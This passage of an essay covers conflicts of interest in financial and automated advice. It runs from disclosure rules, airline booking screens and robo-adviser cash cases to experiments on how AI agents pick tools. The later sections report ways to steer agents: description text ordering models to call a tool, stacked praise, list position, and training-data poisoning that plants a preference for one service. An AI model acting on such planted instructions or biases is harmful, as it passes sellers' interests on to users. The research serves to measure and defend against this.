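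This result is mildly encouraging for AI agents. An agent might get a better answer by letting a tool's provider know that it also consults competitors, at least where the provider can tailor its replies. But if the provider adds a good product to its answer without dropping a bad one, the agent still has to take the bad one out.

India's insurance regulator also created a natural experiment when it required salespeople, from 1 July 2010, to disclose their commission on one type of policy, a whole life product whose savings were invested in shares. Salespeople recommended this product in 80% to 90% of visits by customers who asked about it before the rule, and in 40% to 65% afterwards. Total charges were already public, so the rule newly revealed only the salesperson's share.

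Customers did not get better advice. The salespeople switched to recommending ordinary whole life policies, which paid high commissions that they did not have to disclose, and recommended term insurance no more often than before. The size of the effect is uncertain because the visits before and after the change differed in other respects, such as the mix of companies. Controlling for those differences reduces the estimated fall from 25 percentage points to 19. The direction is plausible, since a disclosure rule that covers one product gives sellers a reason to promote similar products that it doesn't cover. A rule that covered only sponsored entries in a tool's results might likewise lead companies to pay for inclusion in the catalogue or for favourable treatment in the ranking formula.

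Germany required advisers to disclose at the start of a meeting how they earn their money, but according to Schoar this had no noticeable effect, because advisers can easily overwhelm customers with information. Schoar's visitors got less biased advice from advisers with a fiduciary duty, which a later section discusses.

### Advisers who buy what they sell

In *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors*, Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) examined how advisers invest their own money to test whether those who give bad advice know better, as has seemed to be the case so far. According to Alpha Architect's article of the same name, the study's Canadian records cover more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients between 1999 and 2013. The advisers sold funds from outside companies and had no fiduciary duty, so they had ample opportunity to exploit their clients.

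The advisers mostly invested their clients' money as they invested their own. They traded often, chased recent returns, preferred expensive actively managed funds and held too few different investments. Their own net returns of −3% a year were similar to their clients'. Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers kept such portfolios after they left the industry, when they no longer had clients to persuade, which suggests that they had not bought costly funds just to get clients to do the same.

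Payment still had some influence on advisers. *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier draft by the same researchers, reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only their own interests. But differences in advisers' beliefs, which a ban on commissions would not have changed, explained most of the differences in what they earned from clients.

This explanation fits some products better than others. An adviser can sincerely think that a skilled fund manager is worth a high fee. Nobody who compares JPMorgan's two bonds can sincerely think that 9.00% is better than 11.25%, although a broker whose firm offered only the worse one might never have compared them. The Indian case falls between these two. The official study guide for trainee life insurance agents there said that customers could not reproduce whole life insurance by other means, which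 is false for anyone with a savings account. A salesperson could have learned this error in good faith and then had a financial reason not to question it.

Commissions and mistaken beliefs can therefore reinforce each other, and researchers can't separate their effects using sales figures alone. The same problem arises with AI, because a language model may favour expensive funds after training on a lot of fund marketing, even if no one in the present chain is paid. To measure an inherited conflict, an experimenter has to compare the same model's answers with and without the tool's biased recommendation. Otherwise the pass-through rate would include cases where the model would have chosen the expensive fund anyway.

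### Airline reservation screens

In all of these studies, the person who earned the commission spoke to the customer. Travel agents in the late 1970s and early 1980s had an inherited conflict instead, because they relied on screens that airlines controlled.

From 1976, American Airlines and United Airlines placed terminals for their reservation systems, Sabre and Apollo, in travel agencies. A travel agent typed in a route and a date, and the screen listed flights from many airlines, a few at a time. American and United wrote the ranking formulas and put their own flights above more convenient ones from competitors. Some other airlines paid for better positions. Robert Crandall, American's president, told Congress that preferential display was the competitive reason American had built its system.

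Busy travel agents usually booked from the first screen of flights. Estimates from the period put the share of bookings made this way at 70% to 90%, with about half coming from the first line. Customers on the telephone heard only the flights that the travel agent read out. These figures don't give a pass-through rate, since the first flight was often a good one, but they show how many bookings a change in the order could shift.

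The Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, responded in 1984 with rules that barred airline-owned systems from using an airline's identity to rank flights in their main displays. The owners also had to reveal their ranking criteria to anyone who asked and charge participating airlines without discrimination. The rules dealt with the crudest bias but left subtler kinds. For example, a formula that favours connections on a single airline doesn't use any airline's identity, but it helps airlines with large hubs. The Department of Transportation revised the rules in 1992 and let them expire in 2004, by which time US airlines no longer owned the systems.

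An AI agent that calls a flight-search tool closely resembles the travel agent. Neither can inspect the ranking formula, and the traveller learns only what the agent reports. But the AI agent can re-sort the whole list at once, whereas a travel agent had to page through screens while a customer waited.

The comparison is less exact on two other points. Travel agencies themselves took commissions from airlines, sometimes with volume bonuses, so some of the bias in their bookings came from a direct conflict of interest. The Board also supervised only a handful of reservation systems, each with a known owner. Anyone applying its rules to AI tools would face many thousands of providers, most of which do not belong to the sellers they favour.

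### Opioid prompts in doctors' software

Practice Fusion, a San Francisco company, gave medical practices free software for keeping patients' records and earned money from advertisers and drug companies. The software could show a doctor an alert during a visit, such as a reminder that a patient was due for a test. Doctors call these alerts clinical decision support and expect them to reflect medical evidence.

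In January 2020, Practice Fusion admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker, later identified as Purdue Pharma, in exchange for an alert about pain. Purdue paid nearly $1 million. The alert prompted doctors to record a patient's pain level and then listed treatments that included opioids. According to US prosecutors, Practice Fusion let drug companies that sponsored alerts help choose the guidelines the alerts were based on and the conditions that triggered them.

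The pain alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. Prosecutors said that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids, the kind Purdue sold, at a higher rate than doctors who did not. The comparison was not randomised, so we can't tell from it how many prescriptions the alert caused. Purdue's payment went to the software company, and the prescribing doctors received none of it.

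Practice Fusion agreed to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations, which also covered other sponsored alerts and false statements about the software's certification. The settlement went further than disclosure by requiring an independent body to approve any future sponsored alert before doctors saw it. Purdue pleaded guilty later in 2020 to federal charges that included its payments to Practice Fusion.

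Of the three histories, this one is the closest to an AI agent passing on a tool's advice in good faith. The alert appeared where a doctor would look for guidance and presented a paid suggestion as ordinary advice. Neither doctor nor patient could tell from the screen that a drug company had paid for it. The theory of wary and naive customers also gives reason to distrust free software funded by sellers.

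Doctors, however, were better placed to question the alert than an AI agent usually is to question a tool. They could examine the patient, were trained in pain treatment, and were personally responsible for each prescription. They also hadn't asked for the alert, whereas an AI agent calls a tool because it lacks information and may have nothing else to compare the answer with. US law makes it a crime to pay for recommendations of drugs that federal health programmes buy, but a seller of tents or hotel rooms can usually pay for a recommendation legally if the publisher discloses it.

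### Model portfolios and their providers' own funds

Financial advisers often save time by adopting a model portfolio, a ready-made list of funds and the proportion to hold of each. Asset managers create many of these models and also run exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which investors trade like shares. An asset manager that includes its own ETF in a model earns fees on the money that advisers then invest in it. An adviser who adopts the model may place clients in that ETF even while earning nothing from it.

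Jonathan Brogaard, Nataliya Gerasimova and Ying Liu tracked changes to such models from 2010 to 2020. According to InvestmentNews' *Boom in model portfolios slammed in new paper* (2022), they found that a provider was a little more than three times as likely to add an ETF from its own parent company as one from outside. The in-house funds charged 0.06 percentage points more on average, and their year-to-date returns were 0.67 points lower. The researchers found no sign that these funds did better after the recommendation, which would have been the best justification for choosing them.

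Advisers and their clients followed the models. After a model included an ETF, the fund received an extra 1.1 percentage points of new money a month, and demand for it became less sensitive to its fee and past returns. Model portfolios accounted for about $4.9 trillion at the time, so small fee differences could add up to large sums, but on a $10,000 holding, a difference of 0.06 percentage points costs $6 a year. The 0.67-point figure covers returns before the fund entered the model, so it is not an estimate of what clients lost later.

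BlackRock, the largest asset manager, replied that it designs its models as a fiduciary, to meet clients' objectives while controlling risk and cost, and that its platform also offers other companies' funds. A provider may also know its own funds best, but that defence would be stronger if the in-house funds had later performed better, or if the models had included outside funds on equal terms.

The most readily available remedy is for the adviser to compare the fees of the funds in a model portfolio with those of similar ETFs, replace the expensive ones, or choose a model portfolio from a company that runs no funds. Each option brings back some of the work that the model portfolio was meant to save. An AI agent could do the comparison with almost no effort.

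An adviser using a model is otherwise much like an AI agent using a fund-selection tool. Both delegate a choice to a provider with an interest in the answer, and both pass the result to the client under their own name. But an adviser adopts a model once and can review it at leisure, while an AI agent may call a different tool for every request. The adviser also has a licence and a continuing relationship with the client, and could lose either by giving bad advice. Despite these reasons for care, money kept flowing into the recommended ETFs, with less regard to price than before.

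## What robo-advisers' records show about conflicts in automated advice

A robo-adviser is an automated service that recommends or manages an investment portfolio, usually by fixed rules. According to *Turns Out Robots Don't Always Offer Conflict-Free Advice Either*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, warned in a March 2016 report that digital tools "do not necessarily eliminate conflicts of interest" and gave revenue sharing and sales of a firm's own products as examples. Providers used to say that algorithms eliminated the conflicts that traditional brokerages have, because no salesperson earns more by steering a customer towards one product and customers who give the same answers get the same portfolio.

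### From questionnaire to portfolio

Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, which the American brokerage Charles Schwab launched in 2015, works like a typical robo-adviser. A customer with at least $5,000 answers questions about goals, tolerance for risk and how long the money can stay invested. The software uses the answers to choose one of more than 80 ready-made portfolios, each with target percentages for shares, bonds, commodities and cash. It invests everything except the cash portion in ETFs from a list of about 50, then checks the account daily and trades when any part drifts outside its permitted range.

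Charles Schwab's web page for the product, *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios*, gives sample portfolios. A 30-year-old saving for retirement who describes herself as aggressive would hold 88.0% in shares, 3.1% in bonds, 2.0% in commodities and 6.9% in cash. A retired 65-year-old would hold 15.0% in cash.

The customer only answers questions. Employees have already decided which questions to ask, which answers count as cautious, how much of each asset a cautious person should hold and which funds to use. The firm's income can affect several of these decisions. Schwab earns management fees on its own ETFs, so it has a reason to include them. Other companies' ETFs pay it for "shareholder services", which gives it a reason to prefer funds that pay. Trading venues pay it for the orders it sends them, so the venue with the best price may not be the most profitable one for Schwab. Its bank also earns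 income on the cash in customers' portfolios.

Published rules limit some of this discretion. Schwab excludes ETFs that are actively managed, very new or too small, and looks for funds that have low fees and closely track an index. But when several funds pass these tests, the firm can still choose its own funds.

A self-serving portfolio is hard to recognise because firms disagree so much about what a good one looks like. For *Robo-Advice 5.0* (2020), Better Finance, a European investors' association, selected 17 platforms in Europe, Australia, the United States and Singapore, and its researchers answered questionnaires as invented investors. The recommended share of equities for the same investor ranged from 9% to 95%. With recommendations this varied, a few extra percentage points of cash that benefited the firm would hardly look suspicious.

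### How Schwab set the cash share

Schwab charged no advisory fee for Intelligent Portfolios and advertised that it had no hidden fees. It moved clients' cash to its own bank, which lent the money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. Schwab therefore earned more when portfolios held more cash.

From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab's disclosures attributed the amount of cash in its robo-adviser portfolios to a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" that sought optimal returns. But Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions the cash would leave clients with less money for the same risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022). *Ally Invest Settlement Signals Continued SEC Scrutiny of “No-Fee” Robo-Advisors*, by the law firm Manatt, summarises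 the SEC's order and reports that Schwab had set the cash shares in advance to reach minimum revenue targets.

Manatt is more guarded about the harm, saying the cash could reduce returns by about as much as a typical advisory fee under certain market conditions. The size of the loss depends on the period, because holding cash lowers returns when shares and bonds rise and limits losses when they fall.

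Schwab had disclosed part of the conflict. It stated in its brochures that Schwab Bank earned income from the cash, but not that this income had helped to determine the percentage held in cash. A reader who knew about the income but believed in the "disciplined" method would have had little reason to discount the advice.

On 13 June 2022, three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million to harmed clients, made up of about $52 million in profits and interest and a $135 million penalty. They did not admit or deny the findings. They also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing. Gurbir Grewal, the SEC's enforcement director, said the cash share "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

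Clients who sued Schwab over the same product were less successful than the SEC. Six days before the SEC settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed their class action alleging breach of fiduciary duty, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

### What the cash cost investors

A large cash holding costs an investor whatever the money would have earned elsewhere, minus the interest on the cash:

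yearly cost, as a share of the portfolio = cash share × (return on the alternative − interest on the cash)

On a $50,000 portfolio with 10% in cash, a gap of two percentage points costs $100 a year. A competitor's open fee of 0.25% would cost $125. The table shows how large the gap must be for the "free" account to cost as much as the competitor's fee.

| Share of the portfolio in cash | Gap at which the cash costs 0.25% a year |
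|---|---|
| 6.9% (Schwab's sample 30-year-old) | 3.6 percentage points |
| 10.5% (Schwab's sample 40-year-old father) | 2.4 percentage points |
| 15.0% (Schwab's sample retiree) | 1.7 percentage points |
| 30.0% (the most cautious portfolios in 2021) | 0.8 percentage points |

Cautious investors, who hold the most cash, can therefore pay the most for an account with no fee.

In 2021, Backend Benchmarking, a research company that follows robo-advisers, estimated how much Schwab's cash holdings had cost clients. Schwab's portfolios held between 6% and 30% in cash, while other robo-advisers commonly held 1% to 3%. The company simulated putting this money into Schwab's own bond funds instead and found that clients would have earned up to $1.13 billion more over about six years. If Schwab had also charged a 0.30% management fee, they would still have been $531 million better off.

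Schwab would also have made more by charging fees, according to the same estimate. It could have collected $554 million in fees, compared with the roughly $185 million it earned from the cash. If these figures are right, clients gave up about six dollars for every dollar Schwab made.

That ratio is probably too high. Backend Benchmarking projected Schwab's income from the first quarter of 2021, when interest rates were near zero, but rates had been higher in 2018 and 2019. The fee estimate also assumes that as many people would have joined a service that charged them openly. Inderst and Ottaviani's model gives a reason to doubt this, because its naive customers prefer "free" advice and pay through the product instead. Bonds are also riskier than cash. They did well in most of those years, but in 2022 their prices fell sharply and cash would have been the better holding.

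Schwab defends its cash holdings by comparing its portfolios with a different alternative, portfolios that hold a cash substitute, such as an ETF of short-term Treasury bonds, and also charge a management fee. According to InvestmentNews' *Charles Schwab makes its case for using cash in its automated portfolios*, the company found that plain cash did better in nearly all scenarios. This is plausible, because short-term Treasuries usually earn little more than cash. But it doesn't explain why a 30-year-old with an appetite for risk should hold more than twice as much cash as bonds. The disagreement is mainly about what clients would have owned if the bank had earned nothing from their deposits, and a revenue target is poor evidence that they would have owned this much cash.

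Schwab has kept the arrangement, but on terms that give clients more of the interest. Each month it sets the rate on the cash to match the yield on one of its government money-market funds. Charles Schwab's *Schwab Intelligent Portfolios Sweep Program* lists a rate of 3.21% from 1 June 2026. The page also states that the bank earns income on the cash, that clients can't opt out of the cash programme and that the bank can change how it sets the rate with 30 days' notice to Schwab.

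### Own-brand funds at SoFi

SoFi Wealth, a robo-adviser in San Francisco, had a conflict of interest in choosing funds for its clients. On 12 April 2019 it sold other companies' ETFs held in about 20,000 client accounts and replaced them with two new ETFs from its parent company. Many clients owed tax as a result, and SoFi had not considered the tax consequences.

The SEC (2021) found that SoFi had not told clients that it preferred its parent's funds. It also had not told them that it was using their money to promote the SoFi brand and to make the new ETFs easier to trade by investing a large sum in them on their second day of trading. SoFi paid a $300,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

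SoFi moved 20,000 accounts at once with a single decision, whereas a human adviser would have had to persuade clients or at least place orders for them. Unlike in Schwab's case, part of the benefit to the firm was publicity and a successful launch, a motive that a search for commissions would have missed.

### Examinations and the Ally case

In November 2021, SEC staff published the results of their robo-adviser examinations. Dechert's *SEC Division of Examinations Issues Risk Alert Regarding Electronic Investment Advice* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that nearly all the firms received a letter listing deficiencies. Many had not tested whether their software's advice suited clients' objectives. Some questionnaires asked for only a few pieces of information, and many disclosures about conflicts and fees were wrong or incomplete. For example, some firms did not disclose payments from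 companies that recommended them or carried out their trades.

These results show that few firms could prove their software worked as they described it. The better firms tested their algorithms at least every quarter, often with people from outside the programming team. The results don't show that nearly all robo-advisers gave biased advice, since a firm could receive a letter for a missing privacy notice or an out-of-date procedure.

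Some advisers rent a "white-label" robo-adviser, which another company builds, and offer it under their own name. Examiners found that these advisers had no procedures for assessing the provider's practices, such as whether the algorithms performed as intended. The advisers generally couldn't change the underlying code, although many said the provider notified them of changes. The deployer of an AI agent is in much the same position when the agent calls a financial tool, except that the deployer may have no contract entitling it to notice of changes.

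Ally Invest used a version of Schwab's arrangement that was harder to trace. In September 2019 it launched a robo-adviser account that charged no advisory fee and kept 30% of every portfolio in cash. For the next three years, it recommended this account by default to new robo-adviser clients. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Ally Invest Advisors Inc* (2026), an outside clearing broker (a company that holds assets and settles trades for other brokerages) kept the clients' cash and deposited it at several banks, including Ally's own. The clearing broker received interest on the deposits and paid part of it to Ally's brokerage as a rebate. Ally's bank also made money by lending out its share of the deposits.

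Someone who checked only who held the cash would have found a company unrelated to Ally. They would have discovered the conflict only by tracing the interest on the cash through the clearing broker and back to Ally.

Ally told clients that the 30% of their portfolios it kept in cash was a buffer against risk, but it chose that share partly to replace the fee it wasn't charging. Its brochure also said that it based its portfolio management on Modern Portfolio Theory, a method for finding the mix of assets with the best expected return for a given level of risk, but Ally applied the method only to the other 70%. It corrected that statement in October 2022 but did not disclose the conflict until August 2025, more than three years after the Schwab settlement.

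The SEC fined Ally $500,000, again without an admission of wrongdoing. The money went to the US Treasury, whereas Schwab's payment went to clients. Manatt points out that the order contains no finding that investors lost money, so the case establishes that Ally concealed a motive but not whether this cost clients anything.

The problem extends beyond automated services. In June 2026, SEC examiners reported that investment advisers in general were recommending cash programmes that earned them money without fully disclosing the conflict, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Issues Risk Alert on Investment Adviser Conflicts of Interest*.

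### Lower fees and better diversification

Most robo-advisers have faced no such accusation, and good evidence shows that some have helped their customers. Better Finance found no public evidence that any robo-adviser received payments or other benefits for recommending a particular product. It also found that robo-advisers charged far lower fees than banks and traditional advisers, mainly because most of them use cheap index ETFs. Of the nine platforms it had tracked since the previous year, six had cut their costs and none had raised them.

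The survey is better evidence on fees than on conflicts, because its researchers judged independence from what firms published. Two of the 12 platforms they checked did not adequately say whether their advice was independent. This method would have missed the conflict at Schwab, which said it used a disciplined methodology to choose how much of each portfolio to hold in cash. The researchers also had to leave out platforms that demanded bank details or identity documents before showing a recommendation.

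Loos, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robo-advisers and Investor Behavior*, used customer records from a large German retail bank to follow 11,145 people who joined its robo-adviser between 2014 and 2017. About 40% were already clients of the bank, so the researchers could compare their investments before and after joining.

These clients' portfolios became better diversified, and their investment fees fell. The share of index funds in their portfolios rose by 20.6 percentage points from an average of 11.6%. The share of German companies and funds in their equity holdings fell by 10.1 points from 35.4%. Clients also took more risk. The share of risky assets rose by 9.5 points from 44.6%, which is an improvement only for those who had been too cautious.

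The share held in index funds rose most among people who had previously managed their own money, by 21.2 percentage points, compared with 4.7 points among those who had used a human adviser.

People may join a robo-adviser because they have already decided to invest differently, so changes in their investing could be wrongly attributed to the software. To test this, Loos and colleagues used the bank's advertising campaigns, which reached randomly chosen clients at different times. The changes were larger among clients who joined after receiving a campaign message than among those who joined unprompted. This makes it less likely that earlier decisions explain the changes, though the researchers don't claim to have ruled that out. They also had not yet calculated the cost of the extra trading, so it is unclear how much of the gain clients kept.

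The German service also had a rule that ranked the available funds by yearly charge, from lowest to highest, and gave the parent bank's funds no special treatment. Clients had to choose between index funds, actively managed funds and a mixture, because the bank set no default. They could see each fund's charges and past performance before accepting it.

Automation can remove the influence of an adviser's personal habits, such as chasing recent winners, but not that of the company's interests. Loos and colleagues remark that it leaves no room for the biases that human advisers pass on to clients, which is true only of those habits. Schwab and Ally used equally automatic software that still served their own interests. A bank that earned more from its own funds could have changed the ranking rule to favor them and left everything else the same.

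### A chat-based adviser in the laboratory

Most robo-advisers use forms and charts, while AI agents usually converse. Back, Morana and Spann (2021) tested the effect of conversation in *Do Robo-Advisors Make Us Better Investors?*. In their first experiment, 195 people played a trading game with six assets whose prices rose by 6% or fell by 5% in each round. Some assets were more likely to rise than others, but players didn't know which. Half the players could ask for advice from "Charles", a chatbot that had a human picture and could also make small talk.

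Charles always recommended the asset with the highest price. In the game, this advice maximised the player's expected profit, because the asset that had risen the most was the most likely to have the best odds. Charles therefore had no conflict of interest.

Of the 97 players with access to the chatbot Charles, 77 asked for advice at least once. Investors tend to hold losing assets for too long, and Charles reduced this mistake. Players with access sold 23% of the losing positions they could have sold, compared with 14% for players without access. Those with access ended the game with an average of 2,136 points, compared with 2,062 for the other group.

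A second experiment compared Charles with a plain button that gave identical recommendations. Players pressed the button more often than they asked Charles, but they were more likely to follow the advice when it came from Charles. A conversational format can make people more likely to follow advice without making them seek it more often.

The players had no information about Charles's goals, and the researchers note that they had no reason to suspect it of working against them. The experiment can't show whether they would have noticed a paid recommendation. But the content of the advice was the same in both formats, so the players' extra willingness to follow Charles wasn't due to better advice, and a biased adviser might benefit from that willingness too. A later section covers experiments in which language models promote products for a seller.

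The result also suggests a risk when an agent uses a robo-adviser as a tool. The robo-adviser may return a bare list of percentages, which the agent then presents in friendly, personal language. Users might follow the recommendation more readily than if they had seen the original list, although the agent has added no evidence for it.

### Testing an automated adviser from outside

Robo-advisers are comparatively easy to test because they follow fixed rules. An outsider can submit the same answers twice, then change one and see how the portfolio changes. Better Finance's researchers did this by hand with a few invented investors. If the provider allowed it, an AI agent could do it with hundreds. At Schwab, an agent would soon have found that every portfolio held at least 6% in cash, and a comparison with other services would have shown how unusual this was.

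Such a test shows the percentage held in cash but not the reason for it. Schwab's and Ally's clients could see how much cash their accounts held but not why the companies had chosen that amount, and the SEC drew on Schwab's internal analyses in its case against the company. An agent can still protect its user, whether the motive was greed or excessive caution, by working out what the cash costs the user and adding this to the other charges.

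An agent that compares only advertised fees would make the opposite choice. The table on Charles Schwab's web page lists no advisory fee for Schwab's own service, 0.25% for Betterment and Wealthfront, and 0.30% for E*TRADE. The fees may all be accurate, but an agent that ranks services by them puts Schwab first without counting the cash, and so passes Schwab's conflict on to its user.

Testing the agent itself is harder because a language model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a small change in wording can change its recommendation. A tester therefore learns much less from one conversation with an agent than from one completed robo-adviser questionnaire, and has to repeat each question many times to separate bias from ordinary variation.

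Even a thorough test can go out of date overnight. On 12 April 2019, SoFi replaced the outside companies' ETFs in its portfolios with its own. Someone who had examined the portfolios the day before would have found no sign of favouritism.

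## Experiments on which tool an agent chooses

A customer usually picks a robo-adviser once and stays with it, but an AI agent may pick a different tool for every request. A tool can't affect the answer until the agent calls it, so a provider's first chance to gain influence is when the agent chooses a tool. The provider can buy a good position in a registry or spend money on a listing that models tend to pick.

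To test whether a tool's listing influences an agent's choice, researchers offer a model several tools that can all do the job and change one feature of one tool, such as a sentence in its description. They repeat the request with the tools in different orders, so that each tool appears in each position equally often. If the model still picks the altered tool more often, the alteration is the likely cause. Usage figures can't isolate this effect, because a popular tool may be better than its rivals. Most of these experiments record the model's choice without running the tool.

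Experiments have to rotate the order in which tools are listed because order alone can determine which one an agent chooses. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) offered OpenAI's GPT-4.1 two identical tools. It correctly used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. They then balanced the order and added one sentence to a tool's description, calling it "the most effective function for this purpose" and telling models to call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that tool more than seven times as often as its identical competitor. Other additions worked only on some models. Adding "Developed by Google" made GPT-4.1 favor a tool but had no effect on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The most successful sentence combined praise with an instruction, so its effect doesn't show whether praise alone would have been enough.

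### Praise, position and numeric limits

*Advertising to Agents* (Wang, 2026) tested praise separately. Wang built pairs of listings from the same blocks of text. Both listings in a pair had the same description of what the tool does, and neutral filler kept their lengths equal. One listing could also contain praise or a checkable specification, such as the resolution of a weather forecast. The praise took four forms: superlatives ("A world-class weather forecast tool"), popularity among developers, approval from unnamed experts, and promises of delighted users. "Stacked" praise used all four. None of the praise contained a number or mentioned a capability.

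Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, had to call exactly one tool from each pair, and Wang ran every pair in both orders. Wang preregistered a study of praise and a study of listing formats, fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data. Nano's trials covered 11 kinds of task, including weather, email and web search. For budget reasons, mini's praise trials covered only three.

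Stacked praise raised the share of trials in which the model picked the praised tool by about 43 points, from 53% to 96% for nano and from 47% to 90% for mini. A single superlative added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini. A checkable specification added about as much (28 and 40 points), though it costs a provider more to produce than empty praise.

Wang held out three more kinds of task and tested them once, after finalizing the analysis. On these tasks, stacked praise still added 35 points for nano and 31 for mini. No single form of praise had a statistically significant effect, but the tests were too small to reliably detect effects below about 16 to 26 points. The preregistered results are provisional because independent raters have not finished checking whether any of the praise contained a factual claim.

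Position mattered even more than praise. With identical listings, both models picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first than when it came second. Nano still picked the second tool in 98% of trials when that tool's listing had stacked praise. Mini picked a praised tool listed second about as often as a plain tool listed first.

These preferences don't harm the user if both tools can do the job, so Wang also tested pairs in which the praised tool could not. When the mismatch was one of region or language, such as a US-only weather service for a question about Nairobi, neither model ever picked the unsuitable tool. But when the mismatch was numerical, stacked praise raised nano's picks of the unsuitable tool from 16% to 51%, and mini's from 0% to 21%.

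The errors were concentrated in a few tasks. One request involved a 300 MB file, and the two tools had limits of 5 MB and 2 GB. Nano picked the 5 MB tool in 50% of trials without praise and 80% with it. When asked to email 120 people with tools limited to 3 and 500 recipients, nano chose the wrong tool in only 20% of trials with praise. Converting units may have made the file task harder, though Wang notes that six tasks with numeric limits are too few to establish the cause. Wang separated numeric limits from other limits only after seeing the data, so this finding is less certain than the overall effect of praise.

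A financial tool's suitability often depends on numbers too, such as how many funds it covers or how old its prices are. A small model could easily overlook such a figure in a paragraph of praise. Mini made fewer of these errors than nano, but both are much weaker than the strongest models now available, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best current agents.

### Labels, warnings and structured fields

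In an earlier, exploratory experiment, Wang had five models choose between a neutral tool description and a sales-heavy one, and tested whether disclosure changed their choice. One version added a "Sponsored" label to the sales-heavy description. Another added a warning to the system prompt that some tools were commercial partners. The table shows the changes in percentage points for three consumer tasks.

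| Model | Picked the sales-heavy tool, no disclosure | Change with label | Change with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98% | −3 | +1 |
| o4-mini | 99% | −34 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | −26 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 85% | −27 | +3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | −29 | −12 |

The label reduced picks of the promoted tool by 26 to 34 percentage points in four of the five models, but only Claude then picked it less than half the time. The warning had a clear effect only on Claude. These figures are less reliable than those from the preregistered studies, because Wang chose tasks that had already shown large effects, and the sales-heavy text differed from the neutral text in length and in words that suggested extra capability. When Wang allowed for variation between tasks, several of the label's effects, including the one on Claude, were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

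Similar labels have a modest effect in AI shopping. In estimates from September 2025, *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that a "Sponsored" tag cut a product's odds of selection by about a fifth, while a place in the top row nearly doubled them. A seller that bought a place in the top row and accepted the tag would therefore still improve its product's odds.

A label also discloses only payment for the listing. A fund-comparison tool that paid nothing to be listed could carry no label and still take a commission on every fund it recommends.

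Wang's format study tested a change that registries could make, which was to list a tool's limits, such as a maximum number of recipients, in separate fields instead of sentences. For tasks with numeric limits, nano picked the capable tool in 49% of trials when the listings were in prose and the weaker tool's listing included praise, and in 88% when the listings had structured fields and no sales text.

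Most of this gain came from weakening the effect of praise. Without praise, nano already picked the capable tool in 84% of prose trials. When Wang added the sales text back next to the fields, the share fell from 88% to 75%. Mini improved from 89% to 100%, but only because the sales text was gone; adding fields alone did not help it. A registry could add a field showing whether sellers pay the provider, but these experiments did not test one, and someone would have to verify providers' entries.

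Wang recommends structured fields, hiding sales text from agents and randomising the order of listings. A simple model of competition suggests leaving this to registries instead of relying on each provider's restraint. Suppose that two equally good tools each receive half of all calls. Stacked praise multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by nano by about 23, so if only one provider used it, that provider's share would rise to 23/24, or 96%. If the other provider then added praise too, both would return to 50% and gain nothing from the extra text. Yet neither would want to stop, because its own share would fall to 4%, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

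### Why models prefer some equivalent tools

Wang wrote the listings for the main studies, but real listings differ in many ways at once, and models may choose some more often than others without any provider having planned it. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected ten groups of five real services, such as weather forecasts and translation, where any service in a group could answer the same questions. They wrote 100 questions for each group with the help of a language model and asked each question five times, rotating the list so that each service came first once.

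An unbiased model would pick each service 20% of the time. Blankenstein and colleagues measured how far a model departed from this:

bias = ½ × the sum, over the five services, of |share of picks − 20%|

If one service got 60% of the picks and the others 10% each, the bias would be 0.4, meaning that 40% of the picks would have to move to make the shares equal. The maximum is 0.8, when one service gets every pick. The researchers applied the same formula to the five positions in the list and averaged the two results. A model that always chose the same service would average 0.4, with 0.8 for services and zero for positions, and so would a model that always chose the first position, with the two scores reversed.

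The seven models in the main comparison averaged between 0.25 and 0.38. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp relied heavily on position (0.50, against 0.25 for services), while Qwen3 235B relied more on the service (0.33, against 0.17 for position). Position tended to matter most when a model had no strong favourite. Five of the models tended to favour the same services, so a provider whose listing suits one of them may attract calls from several.

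Blankenstein and colleagues then looked for what the favourites had in common. The best predictor was how closely a service's description matched the wording of the user's question, but the seven features they measured together explained less than 40% of the variation in any model's choices. The number of promotional words had little consistent influence. This can be reconciled with Wang's results because Wang added praise to one of two otherwise matched listings, whereas Blankenstein and colleagues compared 50 real services that differed in many respects. Praise could have a large effect on a choice between two similar listings and still explain little of the variation in choices among such different services.

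Training can also create a preference. The researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) that repeatedly described one language-identification service. The model then chose that service 12.8% of the time, up from 0.6%. A provider might gain calls by filling the web with articles about its tool, if model developers later trained on them. Neither a label in the registry nor a randomised list would reveal that training had caused the preference.

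An agent's choice of tool can match a commercial interest even when no provider has paid for it. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* reports that, when free to choose, Anthropic's Claude used Anthropic's own software kit for calling AI models more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost every time. When told that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. Such a preference looks like a direct conflict of interest if the model's maker is also the deployer, though the pattern alone doesn't show that either company intended it.

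To reduce bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a smaller model list the tools that could answer a question and then picked one of them at random. This cut GPT-4.1 mini's average bias from 0.38 to 0.09. The smaller model almost never included an unsuitable tool, but it missed about 11% of the suitable ones. Random choice makes the market fairer to providers but protects users less well. If sellers pay three of five comparison tools, an agent that picks at random still calls a paid one 60% of the time.

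### The names of a tool's inputs

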